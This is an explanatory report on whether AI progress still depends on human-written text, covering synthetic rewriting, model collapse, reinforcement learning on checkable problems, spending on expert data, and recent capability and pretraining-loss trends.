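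Roberts and colleagues challenged the prediction directly by training a model with 22 billion parameters. They measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text. Loss fell from 1.061 with human text alone to 0.983 with 32 percent rewrites. But this run had plenty of human text, so it doesn't show what rewriting does for a large model when text is scarce. A third of the improvement also came from computer code, one of the 16 test sources. The generator had been trained on code, which the educational web pages mostly lacked.

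Their experiments with scarce text stop at 3 billion parameters. They limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of human text and trained each generator from scratch on those tokens, at the same size as the model that would train on its rewrites. At all four sizes, models trained on a mix of human text and rewrites beat the best model trained on human text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 percent, with compute equal to three passes over the text, to 71 percent with 24 passes' worth. The last three passes' worth of compute lowered the best loss by less than half a percent.

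Synthetic mathematical text seems to stop improving models only at large volumes. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes giving pretrained models further training on mathematical material that a 123-billion-parameter model wrote from web pages. It reports that the gains levelled off near 300 billion synthetic tokens, and at fewer tokens for larger models.

### What a rewrite can't add

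The facts in a rewrite come from either its source or the generator's training data. If a generator adds the age of Lake Baikal to a passage that doesn't mention it, it either learned the age from someone else's writing or made it up. Rewriting can therefore carry facts from a generator's training data into a new model, as it did with code in the 22-billion-parameter run, but it can't supply facts that nobody has written down.

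The gains don't depend on such outside knowledge, however. Roberts and colleagues trained their generators on only the same 5 billion tokens, plus 1,000 sample rewrites to teach them the task, and the resulting rewrites still helped. They probably work by showing each fact in more forms, so that a model learns it more thoroughly than from identical copies.

Models often make things up when they write training text. When Yu and Xiong asked an ordinary small model to turn documents into questions and answers, 57 percent of the results had an answer that was wrong or that the source didn't support. After they trained the model with a penalty for such answers, 96 percent of the results were faithful to the source. Without the penalty, the value of the text in the second row of their table fell from 34.1 billion tokens to 13.8 billion.

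Mathematics and code are partial exceptions, because a generator can work out new results there and a program can check some of them.

### Could a model turn talk into prose?

A generator can clean up a transcript. *Recording for Eyes, Not Echoing to Ears* (2024) calls this spoken-to-written conversion, and it means removing filler words and repetitions, correcting recognition errors and making the grammar formal while keeping the content. Applied by hand to the invented dinner conversation, it might give:

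> A household has a minor leak. One member phoned a repairer that morning, but the repairer can't come before Thursday. They decided to wait because the other repairer, whom a speaker's brother once used, is worse.

The rewrite has 33 words instead of 57, and every sentence now makes sense. But "leak" and "repairer" are guesses based on "dripping" and "he", and a fuller text would require the generator to invent the names, the town and the date. The rewrite also leaves out "And?" and "Thursday!", so a model can't learn from it how people talk, and the text is still of no use to a stranger.

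Rewriting should work better on talk that explains something, such as a plumber telling a customer how to stop a drip. In the closest test, *2.5 Years in Class* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba used software to transcribe about 22,700 hours of instructional videos and had a 72-billion-parameter model rewrite the transcripts for fluency. They then trained a model on the text together with pictures from the videos. It averaged 31.1 percent on seven tests with the rewritten transcripts and 26.2 percent with the raw ones. Training on a standard collection of web pages with pictures gave 22.8 percent, so even the raw transcripts did better, though the pictures from the videos may explain much of that difference.

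The finished dataset has about 11,400 tokens per hour of speech, roughly as many as an ordinary transcript. The generator therefore tidied the lessons without condensing them much, presumably because a teacher's explanations were worth keeping. Nobody appears to have published a test of the same method on everyday conversation.

Medical notes that models write from consultations give some idea of how much a rewrite gets wrong. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reported that 1.47 percent of the 12,999 sentences clinicians checked contained something invented, and that the notes omitted 3.45 percent of what they should have kept, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The study's lead authors work for a company that sells software for writing such notes.

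Models invent more when the transcript contains errors. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, a model invented 2.35 percent of its output when it worked from human transcripts of nurses' spoken notes, and 8.98 percent when the transcripts came from speech recognition software that had not been adapted to the task. The share would probably be higher still for dinner-table recordings, where software gets about a quarter of the words wrong.

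The computing would be affordable. At the speed Niklaus and colleagues reached, producing a trillion tokens of rewrites would take about 30,000 chip-hours, or $90,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Recording the conversations would cost about $1.6 billion at the rate the app Neon offered.

### Textbooks from keywords

Kang and colleagues also had a model with 7 billion parameters write textbook chapters, with explanations, examples and exercises, about random keywords from Common Crawl. Models trained on these textbooks alone did notably worse than models trained on raw web pages. Models trained on a mixture of one third textbooks and two thirds web pages overtook those trained only on web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two thirds textbooks never did.

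Niklaus and colleagues found the same pattern in Cosmopedia, a published collection of generated textbooks and stories. A model trained on it scored 10.3, lower than models trained on any of the human text in the comparison except the worst FineWeb pages. A keyword gives the generator far less information than a document does, so the generator fills the page with what it learned in training and tends to write what is most typical. People also write about odd subjects that nobody would think to ask a generator for.

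### Model collapse

If developers replaced human text altogether, these losses would build up. Shumailov and colleagues described the process in 2024 and called it model collapse. It goes as follows:

1. A developer trains a model on human text, and the model writes a large collection.
2. The collection leaves out some rare facts and phrases by chance, and contains some of the model's own errors.
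3. The developer trains a second model on that collection alone. It can't learn what is missing, and it learns the errors as if they were true.
4. The second model writes the training text for a third, which inherits all these losses and adds more.

Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and each model writes 1,000 documents to train the next. Even if every model copied the frequencies in its training text perfectly, there is a 37 percent chance that the first collection would never mention the disease. The chance that it has disappeared rises to 73 percent after five generations and 84 percent after ten. Once it disappears, later models cannot recover it from their training text. According to *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025), the models eventually produce uniform and often meaningless text.

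*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple case, where each model only has to estimate bell-shaped distributions from the previous model's output. After T generations, the expected distance from the original is at least

1 − exp(−T²·d / (128π·n))

A distance of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the size of the smallest sample. T is squared because each generation's random errors depend on a spread that earlier errors have already distorted. The guaranteed minimum distance grows slowly when samples are large. If n is 1,000 times d, it reaches one half after about 530 generations, although real models could collapse much sooner.

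### Keeping the human text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that the result depends on discarding the human text. If each generation trains on the original text plus all the synthetic text so far, the error stays below a fixed limit. In the rare disease example, after ten rounds of synthetic text, each as large as the original, human text would be one eleventh of the mixture, but it would still mention the disease. Developers work more like this, since nobody deletes old web archives when new pages appear. Yu and Xiong similarly found that the value of the text fell from 34.1 billion tokens to 18.3 billion when they trained only on the latest rewrites.

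Much of the dispute is about how to define collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. An error that stays within a limit can still be large, so by that standard, keeping the human text may stop models from getting steadily worse without preventing collapse.

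Dohmatob and colleagues, who take the most pessimistic view, proved that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, according to *Context Collapse* (2026). Kang and colleagues object that the proof covers simplified models such as regressions, and that the supporting experiments were small. In their own runs, rewritten text caused no such stall, even when it made up a third or more of the mixture, but the textbooks did cause the predicted damage. Rewrites may be safer because each one stays tied to a human document. But Kang and colleagues studied only one generation of synthetic text, so their results give little evidence about the effects of later generations.

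Average scores can also hide damage. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B got better at the mathematical skills it already had and worse at its weak ones after further training on accumulated synthetic examples. This training was in following instructions and used far less text than pretraining.

### Machine-written pages in a web crawl

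A developer who trains on recent web pages can't follow these recipes exactly. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies assume the developer controls the process, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels for it. About a quarter of crawled pages now contain some AI writing, mostly unlabeled. Some of these pages are human articles polished by AI, which resemble rewrites. Others are new text generated from a short prompt, which resemble the textbooks in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

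That experiment suggests that a model can tolerate training data that is a quarter machine-written. The comparison with the web is rough, because the web contains text from many models, people choose what to publish, and developers' filters discard most pages. Filters may make the problem worse if they favour machine-written pages, as they did when researchers rewrote ordinary pages in the style of Wikipedia. No published study appears to have measured how AI text included by accident affects a large model.

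Developers can avoid the problem by using old pages. Roberts and colleagues kept only pages archived before 2023. The drawback for a public model is that this rule would also discard everything people have written since.

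## Does progress in AI still depend on more human text?

AI has improved faster since late 2024 than before, although developers of open models have barely increased the amount of text they train on since early 2025. Much of the improvement comes from training after pretraining, in which models practise on problems whose answers a program can check. This needs far less human writing than pretraining does, but people still have to supply the problems, and good ones can run short too.

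### How a model learns by practice

Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text as its writer would have. Reinforcement learning rewards it for solving problems, as follows:

1. The developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as an equation or a broken program that has to pass certain tests.
2. The model makes many attempts, each of which may run to thousands of tokens of reasoning.
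3. A checking program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training software makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

In the simplest version, the adjustment after each attempt is proportional to

(r − r̄) × ∇ log p(attempt)

where r is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward for that problem. The last part is the direction in which to change the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write that attempt again.

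An encyclopedia article on calculus is good pretraining text, but it can't be used for this kind of practice until someone turns it into questions with answers. People may write only a tiny share of the data. Suppose a developer has 100,000 problems of 200 tokens each, and the model makes 100 attempts at each one, averaging 10,000 tokens per attempt. The model then practises on 100 billion tokens of its own, compared with 20 million written by people. Because the checker sorts right answers from wrong ones, the model's errors don't build up as they can when models train on unchecked synthetic text.

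The formula also shows why a model learns less from a problem once it can solve it reliably. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the average reward is p, and the average size of (r − r̄) is 2p(1 − p). That is 0.5 for a problem the model solves half the time, 0.02 for one it solves 99 percent of the time, and 0 for one it never solves. A better model therefore needs harder problems, which fewer people can write.

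Many subjects also have no program that can check an answer, so developers pay people to do it. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes contractors with PhDs, law degrees and medical training who grade models' answers. Experts can also write worked examples, which a model learns to imitate token by token, as in pretraining.

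### What developers spend on experts

Nobody has good statistics on this market. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article from The Verge, cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that put it at more than $10 billion that year, with most of the money coming from about five companies. The article attributes most of the recent improvements in AI to training techniques that use small datasets made by experts.

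*A Stargate for Data* (2026), an essay by Will Depue, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, estimates that spending on training data is about $7 billion a year, not counting what AI companies collect themselves. Depue expects it to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require it to grow about 14-fold, or nearly double every year. One supplier, Handshake, has nearly doubled its annualized revenue from AI training, from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. Depue also calls a rise of more than 10-fold reasonable, which implies only that spending would exceed $70 billion.

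At the $10 a book that AI companies reportedly offer publishers, $7 billion would license about 80 trillion tokens, almost four times the number in all the books ever published. Publishers might not sell at that price, but developers evidently think expert work is worth much more per token than ordinary text.

### Is data already the limit?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference in December 2024 that the industry had reached "peak data", because computing power keeps growing and there is only one internet. The next month, Elon Musk said that AI training had exhausted the sum of human knowledge in 2024 and that developers would have to rely on synthetic data (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*).

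Musk's claim is too strong if taken literally. The largest training totals that developers of open models reported that year were under 20 trillion tokens, while the indexed web holds about 100 trillion usable ones. The claim is closer to the truth for text that is easy to collect, since Common Crawl has only about 33 trillion good-quality tokens.

Depue's essay says developers will soon run out of useful public text, but Depue thinks progress is limited more by what the text covers than by how much of it there is. Much of what people know at work appears nowhere online, including undocumented procedures, the habits of particular offices, and what to do in unusual cases. Better methods can help a model learn more from each document, but they can't supply the missing documents.

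Depue expects current methods to automate most office work once companies have collected such data, and believes models would already be as good at accounting or legal advice as at software if they had comparable data. Depue thinks the last gaps are the most valuable to fill, because a system that can do 99 percent of a job still needs a person. Depue proposes taking a census of what models lack, licensing private archives, and persuading companies to stop deleting their records.

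The essay supports this by comparing fields, not by running an experiment, and code has advantages besides plentiful data. One reader replied that companies with valuable records have little reason to sell them, since that would give their advantage to competitors. The reader would prefer models that learn on the job inside a company and never send what they learn back to the developer.

Depue's argument is an extreme form of a common view. MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data*, an investor's blog post, quotes the researcher Jack Morris, who credits each major advance in AI to a new source of data. He says modern language models came from training on the web, and reasoning models from training with programs that check answers. He expects the next advance to come from another new source, possibly video.

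Optimists expect developers to find substitutes for new text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company would be fine once its models could write good enough synthetic data. The same year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said a data shortage was unlikely to halt progress. The experiments on repeated and rewritten text give this view some support, though most used small models. Even Villalobos, who led the best-known forecast of a shortage, told the journal Nature that the large AI companies did not seem to be panicking.

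### Higher scores from the same amount of text

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests on one scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since then. For models that don't reason this way, the best score rose 6 points a year.

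Three companies have released models that share the same pretraining, some with this kind of reasoning and some without, so more human text in pretraining can't explain the difference between them.

| Pretrained model | Score without long reasoning | Score with reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, then R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 235B, July 2025 versions | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
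| Kimi K2, then K2 Thinking | 140.6 | 146.1 | 5.5 |

Each gain equals about a year of progress at the slower rate. Part of each gain comes from the extra computing the model does while answering, rather than from what it learned through practice.

Comparing open models by the amount of text they trained on also suggests that volume explains little. The totals include repeated and synthetic tokens.

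| Model | Released | Training tokens (trillions) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 | 129.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 36 | 139.6 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 140.6 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 | 146.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 | 149.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 20 | 143.1 |

Kimi K2 scored about a point more than Qwen3 235B after training on less than half as much text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost 10 points more than Qwen3 had a year earlier, with slightly less text. The models also differ in size, design and choice of text, so the table doesn't show how much better any of them would have been with more text.

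Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures, and that the trend for reasoning models was 2 to 3 times as steep as for others. Epoch AI doesn't attribute this to reinforcement learning alone, because developers began to use more computing power for each answer at about the same time. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

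The index jumped again in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Globaia. That is 11.5 points above Claude Fable 5 in June, about twice the gain the trend implies for five months. But Epoch AI recalculates the scale as it adds models, which can move older scores by a few points.

### Pretraining after 2025

Until this year, OpenAI's figures made it look as if practice explained all recent progress and pretraining might have reached its limit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text held out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, released almost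 three years after GPT-4, was hardly better at prediction. On this reading, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after pretraining.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures and found that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. At the later rate, the loss fell by roughly 0.12 between February and November. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that pretraining still improves models.

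More text can hardly be the main cause of the fall in OpenAI's loss. Under the Chinchilla formula with corrected constants, even unlimited text of the same kind could lower the loss of a model trained on 33 trillion tokens by only about 0.024. OpenAI's loss fell about five times as far in nine months. The comparison is loose because the formula describes mixed web text, while OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code. OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and partly to automation of its research.

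The figures are also weak evidence about prose, because a model can get better at predicting one company's code without getting better at predicting encyclopedia articles. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for that.

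### What sped up Anthropic

Anthropic's models have also improved faster since October 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

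METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the speed-up in AI research at Anthropic comes from AI models helping with the work, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. A large new dataset might have set off the speed-up but couldn't explain why it has lasted. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders can't check how that analysis dealt with data.

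Others dispute the cause. The blogger who popularised the Chinchilla results in 2022 suggests, on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic simply got the benefit of reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. Each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

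(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

If Anthropic bought more computing for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive, then AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up. None of these explanations requires more human text, though the reinforcement learning explanation does require a supply of good problems.

### Slower progress where answers are hard to check

METR also measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks and reaches up to 27 hours for public models. The result applies to tasks with checkable answers.

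Models did worse on METR's tests of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Depue's explanation would be missing data. Another is that reinforcement learning has little to learn from when nobody can check an answer quickly. Software can't be used to tell the two explanations apart, because it has plenty of public text and is also easy to check. People have published a great deal of philosophical argument, yet models still did worse at judging it. That favors the second explanation, though one test is weak evidence. Designing tests of AI is hard to check and leaves little in writing, so it fits both explanations.

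Models have also improved at other kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index gives them complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and graphic design. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, so even the best model still failed about five projects in six. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top the capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

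### How a shortage could hide behind progress

Rising scores show that developers have found ways to improve models, but we can't tell from them how fast models would have improved with ten times as much good text, because nobody has trained a model on that much. A shortage of text could have several effects even while the best models keep improving.

One effect of a shortage of human text is higher cost. Developers once took most of their data from the web for free, and they now spend billions of dollars a year on experts. Some of that money pays for teaching skills that no amount of web text would teach, but some probably replaces text that has run short. Rewriting old documents and training on them again also use computing that fresh text would not need. A company with enough money can absorb these costs for years, but a smaller one falls behind.

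A shortage could also slow progress in some subjects and not others. The capabilities index depends heavily on programming and mathematics, so it could rise while models learned little about local law, languages with few speakers, or trades that people rarely write about.

Finally, companies may have moved their spending from pretraining to whatever now brings larger gains, such as practice problems, experiments or longer reasoning. An outsider who sees only the result can't tell whether they did so because text was short or because practice was a better use of the money anyway. OpenAI's flat pretraining loss between 2023 and 2025 could come from a lack of good text, or from a choice to keep models small enough to run cheaply for hundreds of millions of users.

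### Forecasts with dates

Forecasts that data or training would limit AI progress have a mixed record. In 2024, The Information's *Are We Running Out of Training Data?* reported a forecast in Stanford's AI Index that good text would run out that year. Alibaba then doubled its training total by April 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from around the start of 2026, gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. The length of tasks AI could complete was growing about 10-fold a year, partly because reinforcement learning used little computing at first and developers could expand it quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of all computing, it can grow only as fast as the total.

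| Forecast | Date | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good text runs out (AI Index, 2024) | 2024 | Developers found more text in 2025 |
| Growth in task length slows (*METR Time Horizons*) | 2026 or 2027 | Still about 10-fold a year |
| Training runs reach their longest worthwhile length (Epoch AI) | May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029 | Not yet known |
| Demand for text equals the stock (Villalobos and colleagues) | 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 | Open models are behind the trend |
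| Data spending passes $100 billion a year (Depue) | 2030 | About $7 billion to $10 billion |

The 10-fold figure in the second row comes from METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. METR has changed its set of tasks since the forecast, so a modest slowdown could be hard to see. Pachocki expects progress to speed up, with many basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, because AI models will be able to try simple ideas that researchers have overlooked.

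These forecasts give dates, and some give ranges, but none gives the probability that a lack of data will stop progress altogether. Amodei made his low estimate in 2023, before reasoning models, and nobody appears to have published an updated figure in 2026.
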